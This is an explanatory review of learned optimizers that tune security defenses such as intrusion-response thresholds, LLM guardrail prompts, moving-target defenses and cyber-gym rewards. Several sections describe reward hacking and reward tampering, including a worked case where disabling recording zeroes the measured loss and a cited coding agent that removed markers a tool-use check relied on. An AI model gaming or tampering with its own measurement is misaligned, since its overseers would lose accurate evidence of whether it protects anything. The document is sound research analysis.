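# Risks of letting learned optimizers tune their own safety mechanisms

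## How an optimizer comes to tune a defense, and three ways it can go wrong

Protective software depends on settings, such as the level of suspicion at which an intrusion detection system raises an alert, the list of traffic a firewall blocks, and a chatbot's standing instructions about what to refuse. Security staff and engineers have mostly chosen these settings by hand. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, calls that work error-prone and inefficient. Some researchers now use an optimizer instead, a program that searches for the settings or actions that score best on a given measure.

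The optimizer works to raise a score that measures security only imperfectly. If the score rewards speed or low cost, the optimizer may reduce protection below what the system's owners wanted. It may also find a way to raise the score that protects nothing. The likelihood of either outcome depends a good deal on what the optimizer can change and where its score comes from.

### What there is to tune

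A defense parameter is a setting that controls how a protective system acts. In intrusion response, which is reacting to a break-in as it happens, the standard example is a threshold. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform for training automated network defenders. One of its simpler strategies continually estimates, from the alerts so far, the probability that an attacker has got in, and blocks network flows once the estimate passes 0.75. The value 0.75 is not inherently right, because a lower threshold would stop more attackers but also cut off more customers.

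An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. An attacker can often make it mislabel one by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Part of the defense is the design of the classifier's neural network. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) search over such designs, varying the number of layers, their types and how they are connected. The number of layers is a security setting if it changes how often the attack works.

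A guardrail is a filter that inspects what goes into or comes out of a language model. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) makes one from a general-purpose language model by giving it a system prompt (the instructions a model reads before each input) that tells it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models return no probability with the answer, so there is no threshold to adjust and the guardrail can be tuned only by rewording the prompt. This is harder than adjusting a threshold because prompts can't be neatly ordered from lenient to strict.

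### Propose, measure, keep

Three kinds of optimizer do most of this tuning, and they share a loop: propose a change, measure the result, keep what scores well.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that maximize a numerical score, called the reward, over time. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the program observes (say, the alerts on each machine) to what it does (restore this machine, block that connection). Here, proposing means trying actions, and keeping means shifting the policy toward those that earned more reward. Training takes thousands of actions, and few companies would allow it on their live network. Even in CSLE's virtual copy of a network, a single attack or reconfiguration can take minutes, compared with milliseconds in simulation, so Hammar trains policies in simulation and tests them in the copy. Much of the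 field works only in cyber gyms, which are simulated networks with a scripted or learned attacker. After training, an RL policy keeps making decisions rather than leaving behind a fixed threshold.

AutoML is automated search over model designs and training settings. NERO-Net does it by imitating evolution. The program makes altered copies of a parent design, trains each one, and measures how many pictures it labels correctly and how many of those it still gets right under a quick one-step attack. The fittest design becomes the next parent. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried the same sort of search on a chatbot's guardrails, as a small proof of concept. Four optional passages of safety instructions and three filter modes make 48 combinations, and an off-the-shelf search program needed 24 quick trials to find settings about as good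 as the best of the 48. (The winner used the filter's "mild" mode, which, oddly, was the tougher one. It replaced a reply once the estimated probability of harm reached 0.5, while "strict" waited for 0.8.)

A generative optimizer is a language model that proposes changes to code, prompts or rewards and keeps those that score best. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) used one to improve guardrail prompts for AI agents. In each round, the model reads the current prompt and logs of its failures, looks for the weakness behind them, edits the prompt, scores the new version on a development set, and accepts or rejects it. The target was balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless cases let through), with false alarms capped at 1%.

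These optimizers differ in how much they can propose. Abdulkadir's search could return only one of 48 combinations that a person had written down beforehand, whereas a language model with permission to edit files can propose options nobody listed.

None of this requires an optimizer to understand security or have a hidden motive. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping whatever scores high can be enough to concentrate a scorer's mistakes.

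### The score, and an example

People who want a program to secure a network have to build its reward from a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for security such as the number of compromised machines or the share of test attacks blocked. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy metric without achieving what people meant it to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They write that a higher score goes along with better work early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the program into unfamiliar territory where that stops being true.

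Suppose a network faces 10 attacks a day. A strict threshold misses 1 attack and blocks 100 legitimate sessions, while a loose one misses 4 and blocks 10. To compare them, someone has to decide how many false blocks are as bad as one missed attack. If that number is *p*, the strict threshold's daily penalty is *p* + 100 and the loose one's is 4*p* + 10. These are equal at *p* = 30, because the strict threshold stops 3 more attacks but blocks 90 more legitimate sessions, or 30 for each extra attack stopped. The optimizer picks the loose threshold when *p* is below 30 and the strict one when *p* is above 30.

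Suppose the defense also has a setting that stops it from recording sessions, and therefore from blocking them. Without records, no missed attacks or false blocks can be counted, so the measured loss is 0 even though all 10 attacks succeed.

| Setting | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate sessions blocked | Measured cost | Cost at *p* = 10 | Cost at *p* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 100 | *p* + 100 | 110 | 200 |
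| Loose | 4 | 10 | 4*p* + 10 | 50 | 410 |
| Recording off | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A faithful trade at a wrong price

Leaving aside the recording switch, suppose the owners set *p* at 20, when an intrusion really harms them as much as 200 false blocks would. The optimizer picks the loose setting because its daily total is 90, against 120 for strict. With *p* at 200, the totals would be 810 for loose and 300 for strict. The optimizer did what its owners asked, since every count was right and it found the lowest total. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this misweighting, where the reward contains the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance.

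Real reward functions contain many such trade-offs. Abdulkadir's score gave a weight of 0.4 to malware requests that succeeded, 0.4 to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules), 0.1 to harmful-looking replies to harmless prompts, and 0.1 to delay. One point of attack success therefore counted as much as four points of delay, on a normalized scale. Abdulkadir picked those weights by hand, with no particular product in mind, and lists this as a limitation. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025), a simulated defender is penalized for each harmless request it slows down, and under the baseline settings it settled on cautious tactics with few false positives. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) object to adding up many penalties and bonuses, because doing so sets potentially arbitrary trade-offs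 between the state of a network and the actions of its defender.

An optimizer can also make a defense too strict. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network defender that locks every account because its rewards are misaligned. In the threshold example, setting the penalty for false blocks to 0 would have the same effect, because blocking everybody would miss no attacks and incur no penalty.

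At least people can argue about this failure. The weight is a number in a file, and somebody who thinks 20 is too low can change it.

### A metric satisfied without security

Suppose instead that the 10 attacks are a test set that a script replays every day from the same machine. A rule that blocks that machine catches every attack and blocks no legitimate users, so its penalty is 0 however we weight the two kinds of error. The records are accurate, but the rule still lets in an attacker who connects from a different address.

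Valentim and colleagues ran into a real case of this, which they call a "robustness trap". Their search measured attacked accuracy only on the pictures that a network had labeled correctly before the attack. In preliminary experiments, some networks gave nearly every picture the same label. With ten equally common classes, such a network labels about one picture in ten correctly. An attack can almost never change those labels, because they hardly depend on the picture, so a useless network looks robust. The search now penalizes any network that gives a single label to more than 90% of the pictures.

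Tuning a prompt can fail in the same way. Wahi reports that in one production system, a single prompt change raised a judging model's approval rate for the stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision at identifying actual defects did not change. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. Something similar could happen in Abdulkadir's setup, because the same classifier filtered and graded the chatbot's replies, so any harm it could not detect would pass the filter and also be missing from the score.

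Pan and colleagues distinguish rewards that measure the wrong thing from rewards that measure the right thing over too small an area. In their traffic simulation, they rewarded high average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The larger neural networks learned to stop a car from ever merging onto the highway, which kept the cars already there moving and raised the average speed. The researchers built nine faulty rewards. Four of the five with a wrong measure or too narrow a scope lowered the true reward, compared with one of the four with wrong weights. Nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the dangers, and a bad enough weight would presumably do as much harm, but the results give some reason to worry more about what a score leaves out than about its exact weights.

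### Interference with the measurement

The setting that stops recording is worse because neither of the obvious repairs fixes it. Raising *p*, the penalty for a missed attack, does not help because 0 is less than *p* + 100 however large *p* is, and nor does a better test set, because the results of the new attacks would not be recorded.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering, which means inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent can tamper by changing the reward function or the information that reaches it, and switching off the recorder changes the information. According to the paper, an agent has a reason to tamper when it can interfere and interfering raises the reward it observes. In the example, interfering always raises the reward, so whether the optimizer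 has a reason to tamper depends only on whether it can set the recording switch.

Wang and colleagues put tampering with tests, logs and observation channels at the top of a four-level scale of reward hacking. Such tampering has already happened in practice. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, removed the markers that a check on its tool use relied on.

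Researchers do not entirely agree on where gaming a score ends and tampering with it begins. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, files the overwriting of a grading function under tampering but the modification of tests under gaming, while Wang and colleagues put both in one class. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who gave reward hacking its first formal definition, find the distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward could in principle forbid tampering whose effects it can register. (The owners of the network could charge 1,000 for every hour without records.)

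A workable test for a defense is still to have someone recount the missed attacks from records that the optimizer could not touch. With the rule that blocks the one test machine, the recount again shows no missed attacks, so the fault is in the test. With recording off, the recount shows 10 missed attacks. If the recount matches the original count and the owners are still unhappy with the loose threshold, they are objecting to *p*.

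### Four positions on what to do

Hammar's work on intrusion response represents the view that people should specify how much harm attacks and disruptions do, then let the optimizer find a better balance between them than a hand-set rule does. Bates and colleagues would change the reward, replacing long lists of penalties with a reward given only in the few states that matter, such as a network with no compromised machine. Jawad and colleagues set a hard limit that no gain in score can outweigh. A prompt must first keep the missed-attack rate under a fixed level, and only then is it ranked by how much harmless traffic it lets through. A fourth approach is to keep the safety function out of the optimizer's reach altogether. Kachuee and colleagues do this on a small scale by barring the model that edits their guardrail prompts from changing the code that scores them.

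## The case for learned tuning: defense as a cost to be minimized

Anyone who sets an alert threshold by hand is already weighing missed attacks against false blocks. In the ten-attack example, an analyst who picks the strict threshold acts as though one missed attack were worse than 30 false blocks, and an analyst who picks the loose one acts as though it weren't. Probably neither has thought about the number. The case for learned tuning starts from the fact that every defense trades protection against disruption, so the owners may as well specify how much worse a missed attack is than a false block and let an optimizer find the settings that minimize the combined harm.

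The speed of attacks strengthens the case for learned tuning. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) built a working copy of a company network and ran scripted attacks on it. Their expert attacker broke into four servers in 16 steps of 30 seconds, or eight minutes. They chose that pace, but even at a quarter of it, a person would have only about half an hour to read the alerts, decide what they mean and get permission to cut off customers.

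It is also hard to find one strategy that works in every situation. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2023) tested eight strategies for reconfiguring a web application against several kinds of simulated attacker. On the smaller data set, no strategy was best against every kind of attacker.

### From cost-sensitive detection to games

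The idea goes back at least to *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (2000), by Lee, Fan and colleagues. They listed four costs of an intrusion detection system: developing it, running it, damage from successful attacks, and responding to attacks. They proposed using machine learning to build detectors with the lowest total cost instead of the highest accuracy. By that measure, a detector that misses more attacks can still be better if the ones it misses do little harm.

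Lee and colleagues could not add the computing cost of running a detector to the cost of damage and response because the two had no common unit, a problem that still persists. They suggested that each site decide in its own policy how to convert one into the other.

A detector judges one event at a time, but a response takes many steps, and early steps change what is possible later. Reinforcement learning suits such problems, and Hammar and Stadler trace its use in intrusion prevention to three papers from 2000, 2005 and 2008. Other researchers used game theory because attackers react to defenders. In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) trained a simulated attacker and defender against each other on a four-node network. Sensible strategies emerged, but training had trouble converging because each side's improvement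 changed the problem for the other. The winner of each game got +1 and the loser −1, so the defender was not penalized for disrupting the network. Their next model included that penalty, but its attacker no longer learned.

### Intrusion response as a stopping problem

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) models a company that runs servers behind a public gateway used by both customers and attackers. In the simplest version of the model, the defender only decides when to close the gateway. This is an optimal stopping problem, like deciding when to sell an asset or stop interviewing job candidates.

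The network is in one of two states, with an intrusion under way or without one. Time moves in 30-second steps, and in each step an intrusion begins with probability 0.2 if it hasn't already. The defender can't see the state. It sees three counts for each step, namely severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, and then either continues or stops. Stopping blocks all outside traffic, which ends both the intrusion and the service. The rewards are:

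| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −90 |
| Stop | −100 | +100 |

(The −90 is 10 for keeping the service up, minus 100 for being under attack.)

The defender uses the three counts only to update its belief, which is the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything it has seen so far. Suppose the belief was 0.10. An intrusion may have started since then, which raises the belief to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the new counts are three times as likely during an intrusion as in normal operation, Bayes' rule gives (3 × 0.28) / (3 × 0.28 + 0.72), or about 0.54.

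If the defender's belief is *b*, stopping earns 200*b* − 100 on average, and continuing earns 10 − 100*b* in the current step. Based on those amounts alone, the defender should stop once *b* reaches 110/300, or about 0.37. But a defender who continues can still stop one step later, after seeing another round of alerts. As long as the alerts are reasonably informative, that option has value, so the real cutoff is higher.

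The beliefs at which stopping is best form one unbroken range, from some cutoff up to 1. The average reward for stopping is a straight line in *b*, and the best reward the defender can get by any means is a curve that bends upward and never dips below that line. Stopping is best where the two meet. If they meet at two beliefs, they also meet everywhere in between, because an upward-bending curve can't rise above the straight line joining two of its own points. The range includes 1 because, when the defender is certain of an intrusion, stopping earns 100, while waiting one step first earns −90 + 100 = 10.

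This result greatly strengthens the case for learned tuning. Because the best policy reduces to one number, an optimizer doesn't have to search through every possible response to every possible history of alerts, and people can read and argue about that number.

Hammar and Stadler then trained a neural network on the problem, giving it only the time and running totals of alerts and logins, not the belief. It still learned something close to a threshold, usually stopping once total alerts passed about 130. Simple rules did much worse. Stopping at the first alert closed the gateway too early in 80% of episodes, and always stopping at step 6, just after the average start of an intrusion, did so in 50%.

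### Three stops and how to tune them

In the fuller 2021 model, the defender has three stops and uses them in a fixed order. It first revokes all user certificates, which recovers hijacked accounts, then drops traffic from addresses the detection system has flagged, and finally shuts the gateway to everyone. Beating the novice attacker takes one stop, the experienced attacker two, and the expert three.

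Hammar and Stadler prove that each stop has its own threshold, and that the thresholds stay the same or rise as the defender uses up its stops. The defender can therefore take mild action on weak suspicion and save blocking the gateway for strong suspicion. With more than one stop, the proof needs an extra condition, roughly that higher counts always point more strongly toward an intrusion. They checked their measurements and judged this condition reasonable.

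The proof shows that good thresholds exist but not what they are. To find them, Hammar and Stadler wrote an RL algorithm called T-SPSA, which works like this:

1. Start with random thresholds.
2. Flip a coin for each threshold to decide whether to nudge it up or down.
3. Run one simulated episode with the nudged thresholds and another with every nudge reversed.
4. Compare the two total rewards, and move all the thresholds a little toward the version that earned more.
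5. Repeat with smaller and smaller nudges and moves.

For example, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 might become 0.35, 0.45 and 0.75 in one episode and 0.25, 0.55 and 0.65 in the other. The algorithm actually nudges a transformed version of each threshold, so that the threshold stays between 0 and 1. The result of a single comparison is mostly chance, but this averages out over thousands of comparisons. Each update takes two episodes, however many thresholds there are. The method can get stuck on thresholds that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so Hammar and Stadler run it several times from different starting points.

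### Testing on a digital twin

The learned thresholds are useful only if the simulator generates a realistic number of alerts for each intrusion. Hammar and Stadler measured alert counts in their digital twin, a copy of the network that ran 31 components, including web servers, databases and the intrusion detection system, as software containers on one large server. Simulated customers used the services while the attackers ran real exploits. The researchers recorded 21,000 steps, a little over a week of running time, and used the counts to drive the simulator. Each policy trained for 10,000 simulated episodes, or about four hours, before it was tested in the twin.

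The learned policies stopped nearly every intrusion and seldom acted before one had begun. They scored close to an imaginary defender who knew exactly when the intrusion started, and did only slightly worse in the twin than in simulation. In simulation, three learned thresholds also beat a standard detection method with a single threshold of 0.75. The policies did less well against the experienced and expert attackers, whose alerts looked mostly like ordinary traffic, and they more often acted too early against them.

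These are good results, but the test was narrow. Each evaluation in the twin used 5 episodes, against 500 in simulation. Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker, which in effect gives the defender advance information about which attacker is coming and how many stops it will take. The learned policies also beat Snort, a widely used intrusion prevention program, but scoring Snort required the researchers to choose a conversion, and they counted 100 dropped packets as one stop.

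They acknowledge their larger assumptions, which are that the attacker follows a fixed script whatever the defender does and that the defender learns when to act but not which action to take. Later chapters of Hammar's thesis consider attackers who adapt. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) applied the approach beyond office networks, training responses for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control industrial processes. They found these responses effective against several types of attack, again on an emulated system.

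### Moving targets

The same reasoning applies to moving target defense, which changes a system's configuration from time to time so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Each change costs money or causes downtime, so the defender has to weigh that against the added protection when deciding how often to make changes.

*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) models ten servers under repeated probing. An attacker's first probe of a server has about a 5% chance of taking it over, and the tenth has a 39% chance. The defender can reimage a server, which wipes it and throws the attacker out but takes it offline for seven steps. Reimaging carries no separate fee, but the defender earns less while the server is down. The attacker and defender train in turn, each against the best mix of strategies the other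 has so far, until neither can do better.

The result somewhat weakens the claim that fixed rules can't keep up. Against three scripted attackers, one of the fixed rules scored between 88.8 and 93.0, while the learned defense scored about 88 each time. The learned defense did better only against the learned attacker, by 92.4 to 91.3. Other fixed rules scored as low as 55 against some attackers, so the main benefit of learning may be that it avoids the risk of picking a bad rule, rather than that it outperforms a good one.

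Eghtesad and colleagues also noticed that the discount factor, which most engineers would consider a technical setting, could stop a defender trained this way from defending. RL programs usually multiply future rewards by a discount factor, such as 0.9, for each step of delay, so a benefit 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its value. Reimaging lowers the reward immediately and brings its benefit later, so with a factor of 0.9 the best policy may be never to reimage anything. With a factor of 0.99, the same benefit keeps 82% of its value, but training becomes harder.

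Viswanathan and colleagues penalize a defense for damage from attacks and, by a known amount, for every switch between configurations. On their smaller data set, a strategy with complete knowledge of what attackers wanted did badly because it switched about 500 times in 1,000 steps. Their own method estimates how well each configuration holds up and subtracts the switching penalty before choosing one. On larger synthetic data sets, it roughly matched the fully informed strategy without any advance knowledge of the attackers.

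The researchers warn, though, that no algorithm comes with a strong guarantee against an attacker who watches earlier moves and adapts. The shortfall from the best single configuration can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Good results are evidence about the attackers the researchers tried, but they don't guarantee the same performance against others.

The threshold also appears in *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025). Their defender earns 1 for each step it controls a single system and pays a fixed cost to reimage it. They prove that, against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender does best by reimaging once its belief that the attacker has taken over passes a cutoff. They tested this only in numerical simulations.

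### Paying for accuracy with backdoors

Federated learning trains one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. The devices send proposed updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls a device can use its updates to plant a backdoor, so that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer to any input carrying a secret mark.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) uses RL to decide how far to trust each device. The server checks an update's direction, its size and its effect on a small test set, and uses these to estimate whether the device is malicious. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action, then raises, lowers or keeps the device's trust score, which sets how much the device's updates count. The reward adds the model's accuracy and a term for penalizing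 the right devices, each with a weight of 1, and subtracts needless penalties and the attack success rate, each with a weight of 0.5.

Palit concludes that this controller achieves the best trade-off between robustness and accuracy of the four. Its model labeled 61% of test pictures correctly, while the other three stayed around 16%. However, the backdoor worked on it 41% of the time on average, the highest rate of the four. Comparing the backdoor rates is a bit unfair, since a model that recognizes almost nothing isn't worth defending and the other controllers' results varied widely from run to run.

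In a separate baseline experiment with the controller, attack success rose from 1% in the first round to 43% in the fiftieth, while accuracy rose from 19% to 62%. With these weights, a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a two-point rise in attack success. The accuracy gain therefore adds about 44 points to the reward and the backdoor subtracts about 21, so the two terms together increase the reward.

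A supporter of learned tuning would answer that the owner should raise the penalty assigned to a backdoor, as Palit recommends if attack success drifts upward. This might not help much, because the system scored 0.53 at telling malicious devices from honest ones, where 0.5 is guesswork. A higher penalty would push the controller to punish attackers more but wouldn't help it identify them.

### A price that changes during the attack

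Cutting a server off the network may be absurd when someone is only scanning it and obviously right when they are copying the customer database. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, try to build this into the reward. Their program estimates from logs and network alerts how far a long, stealthy intrusion has got, then picks one of 29 actions. Each action has a cost, from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.90 for rolling a machine back to an earlier snapshot. The security score for a step is 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the attacker stays put and 0 if the attacker advances. The reward multiplies that score by one weight and subtracts a tenth of the action's cost multiplied by another, and both weights depend on the stage:

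| Stage | Weight on security | Weight on disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Initial compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Privilege escalation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lateral movement | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Command and control | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Exfiltration (stealing data) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the values Phan and colleagues list, the weight on disruption rises in later stages, although they write that it typically falls so that drastic action is penalized less. The weight on security rises almost in step, so from reconnaissance onward the ratio between the two barely changes, and the weights mostly change how much each stage counts.

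The weights do seem to help. On a test network of six virtual machines, DeepStage kept the attacker from reaching critical stages, such as the last two, in 84.7% of episodes. A version with every weight set to 1 did so in 76.7%, and an earlier RL defender did so in 68.5%. But if those runs used the listed values, a lower penalty for containment late in an attack can't explain the improvement.

Taken literally, the listed values also reward a defender more for containing a data thief than for having no thief on the network. A defender that holds an attacker at the exfiltration stage earns 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 per step, minus at most 0.18 for the action, while a defender on a clean network earns 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The 84.7% figure suggests that DeepStage did not learn to exploit this, perhaps because it had no practical way to. A stronger optimizer might find a way, and it would then be maximizing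 the reward as written.

### What the position has to assume

The argument for learned tuning only works if the penalties and rewards are roughly right, and the researchers chose theirs mostly to make the experiment workable. In the one-stop model, closing the gateway by mistake carries a penalty of 100, equal to the reward for ten steps, or five minutes, of service. The company also loses whatever reward it would have earned before the intrusion began. A real company that locked out all its customers by mistake would probably take more than five minutes to notice.

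The three-stop model's penalties are stranger. Its formula divides the loss from an ongoing intrusion by the number of stops needed to end it, so each step counts as a loss of 10 with the novice attacker inside but only 3.3 with the expert inside. An owner would probably not choose to penalize the novice's intrusion more heavily. These problems don't undermine the threshold proofs, which hold for a range of penalties, but how sensible the resulting threshold is depends on the penalties chosen.

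The measurements also have to be accurate, and the experiments relied on information that isn't available on a real network. Hammar and Stadler point out that they can compute the exact reward in training and testing but not after deployment, because it depends on whether an intrusion is under way, which the defender doesn't know. DeepStage's security score likewise comes from stage labels recorded by the program that runs the attacks.

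A policy that stops learning before deployment can still work despite this, provided the real network resembles the copy. A policy that keeps learning needs a substitute score, most likely built from alerts and logs. Phan and colleagues describe a defender that updates from feedback after each action, and its actions include changing how much the machines log. This was harmless in their testbed because the attack program kept its own record of what actually happened. On a live network, the defender's actions would help determine the evidence used to score it.

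## The case for repairing the reward

Hammar and Stadler's one-stop model has only four numbers in its reward table, and even those are hard to justify. Programs that train in cyber gyms usually face many more, with separate penalties and bonuses for each kind of machine lost and each action taken. Engineers call this a dense reward because the program gets feedback at almost every step. Bates and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute argue that hand-built dense rewards push defenders toward weaker and riskier strategies. They recommend sparse rewards, which give points in only a few states, and think this fixes most of the problem if those states match the owners' goal and come up often enough in training.

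The ratios between penalties set the arbitrary trade-offs they object to. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) penalizes its simulated defender 40 points for closing a port (an entry point for network traffic) and 8 for blocking a normal request, which makes closing a port as bad as blocking five normal requests. People can check what each ratio implies when there are two or three such numbers, but it is hard to tell which ratio produced a given behavior when there are a dozen and their effects play out over 100 steps.

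### How the penalties got there

Designers had good reason to start penalizing a defender's actions, because a defender could otherwise win by disconnecting every machine. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) introduced Yawning Titan, a gym from the UK government that treats a network as a set of connected points, with no operating systems or software. Each machine has a vulnerability between 0 and 1, and the attacker has a skill rating. An attack succeeds with probability skill² / (skill + 1 − vulnerability). An attacker with the top skill of 1 takes over a machine of vulnerability 0.5 two times in three, and a machine of vulnerability 1 every time. In the paper's experiments, the defender could restore a machine or cut it off from the others, and Andrew and colleagues penalized both actions to rule out that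 easy win.

In the part of Yawning Titan's public reward code that Bates and colleagues list, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a machine, 10 for isolating one and 8 for adding a deceptive one, and gains 0.5 for doing nothing. It also loses 1 point for each compromised machine, but only once the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. On those terms alone, a defender with 3 of its 10 machines compromised gains 0.5 by doing nothing and loses 1 by restoring one of them.

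CAGE 2, a public competition scenario, is more realistic. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe a factory network with three parts: user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational section containing the server that keeps the factory running. The attacker starts on a user machine and tries to work its way to that server and disrupt it. The defender has 145 possible actions. At each step its reward is:

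−0.1 × (ordinary machines held − 1) − (servers held) − (1 for restoring a machine) − (10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server)

"Held" means the attacker has full control. The formula leaves out one ordinary machine, the attacker's starting point, because the defender can't remove the attacker from it. If the attacker holds three ordinary machines and one server, and the defender restores a machine, the reward is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

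Restoring a user machine therefore carries the same penalty as leaving it under the attacker's control for ten steps. Bates and colleagues suspect that this teaches defenders to neglect user machines, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the operational server. The formula also gives the same penalty for losing an enterprise server as for losing the operational server, even though losing the operational server is much closer to disaster.

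The software didn't always apply the formula properly, either. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty. They released a corrected version and a faster rewrite, MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 1,000 times as fast when simulating many networks at once.

The Turing Institute researchers first tried changing the size of the penalties in CAGE 2. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) also tested positive rewards and a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Training was sensitive to both the absolute and the relative size of the penalties. The researchers later called these results inconclusive and noted that they had judged the defenders only by total reward.

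### Compromises that ordinary scoring misses

In both gyms, the attacker and defender take turns within each step, and the software calculates the reward at the end of the step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, the count of compromised machines is the same as if nothing had happened. On a real network, the attacker might have copied files or stolen passwords before the defender restored the machine.

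Bates and colleagues therefore count compromised machines inside the simulator during the step as well as at its end. Their ground-truth score for a step is:

score = max(compromised machines within the step, compromised machines at its end)

Suppose an attack brings the number of compromised machines to three and the defender then restores one. The count at the end of the step is two, but the score is three. Lower scores are better, and the researchers average them over all steps. Because the score doesn't depend on the training reward, it can compare defenders trained on different rewards.

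In Yawning Titan, for example, the researchers had the attacker strike in 90% of steps and made every machine so vulnerable that attacks never fail. When the attacker moves first, no defender can average below 0.9. Defenders trained on a sparse reward, which gave one point for each step that ended with no compromised machine, averaged exactly 0.9. They also earned all 100 possible points, the same score they would have earned if the attacker had never got in.

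They did this by restoring a machine at every step. Neither the sparse reward nor the ground-truth score penalizes that, although restoring a real machine interrupts whoever is using it. The dense-reward defenders also restored machines often, 81 to 88 times per 100 steps. The ground-truth score is a good check on how far an attacker got, but the owners would need a separate measure of disruption.

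### Five rewards compared

The 2026 study compared these rewards:

| Reward | In Yawning Titan, at each step | In MiniCAGE, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user section |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
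| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for restoring one, −0.25 for placing a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The Yawning Titan networks were lines of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines, and the attacker always entered at the same point. In the main experiments, the defender could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy to catch the next attack. Bates and colleagues also varied who moved first. In the random version, the order alternated from step to step, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row.

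For each combination of reward, network size and turn order, they trained 25 defenders from different random starts and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Most of the training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular RL algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in each update. The averages below are numbers of compromised machines, by ground-truth score:

| Reward | All settings | 50 machines | Random turn order |
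|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 6.58 | 4.50 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 9.75 | 6.91 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 16.06 | 13.24 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 17.78 | 11.75 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 26.76 | 12.54 |

The gap between the two best rewards and the dense ones is far too large to be due to chance, and it also appears in the worst 5% of results. It comes mostly from the bigger networks. With two machines, the complex dense reward scored slightly better than sparse positive-negative (0.85 against 0.92, where lower is better). With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 runs with each of the two best rewards found a perfect defense, and none of the dense runs did.

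Even with the best reward, sparse positive-negative, defenders did poorly in the hardest setting, which had 50 machines and random turn order. Bates and colleagues consider that order the most realistic. The defenders averaged 18 compromised machines, but the best single run averaged 0.94, so a good defense existed and most runs failed to produce it.

The sparse negative reward did badly because its penalty applies only when the attacker holds the entire network. A defender soon learns to prevent that and then gets no signal about how to improve. A network with 49 of 50 machines compromised also receives a perfect score. In the attacker-first setting, defenders trained with this reward earned an average of 0.0, the highest possible, while the attacker held 9.3 machines on average.

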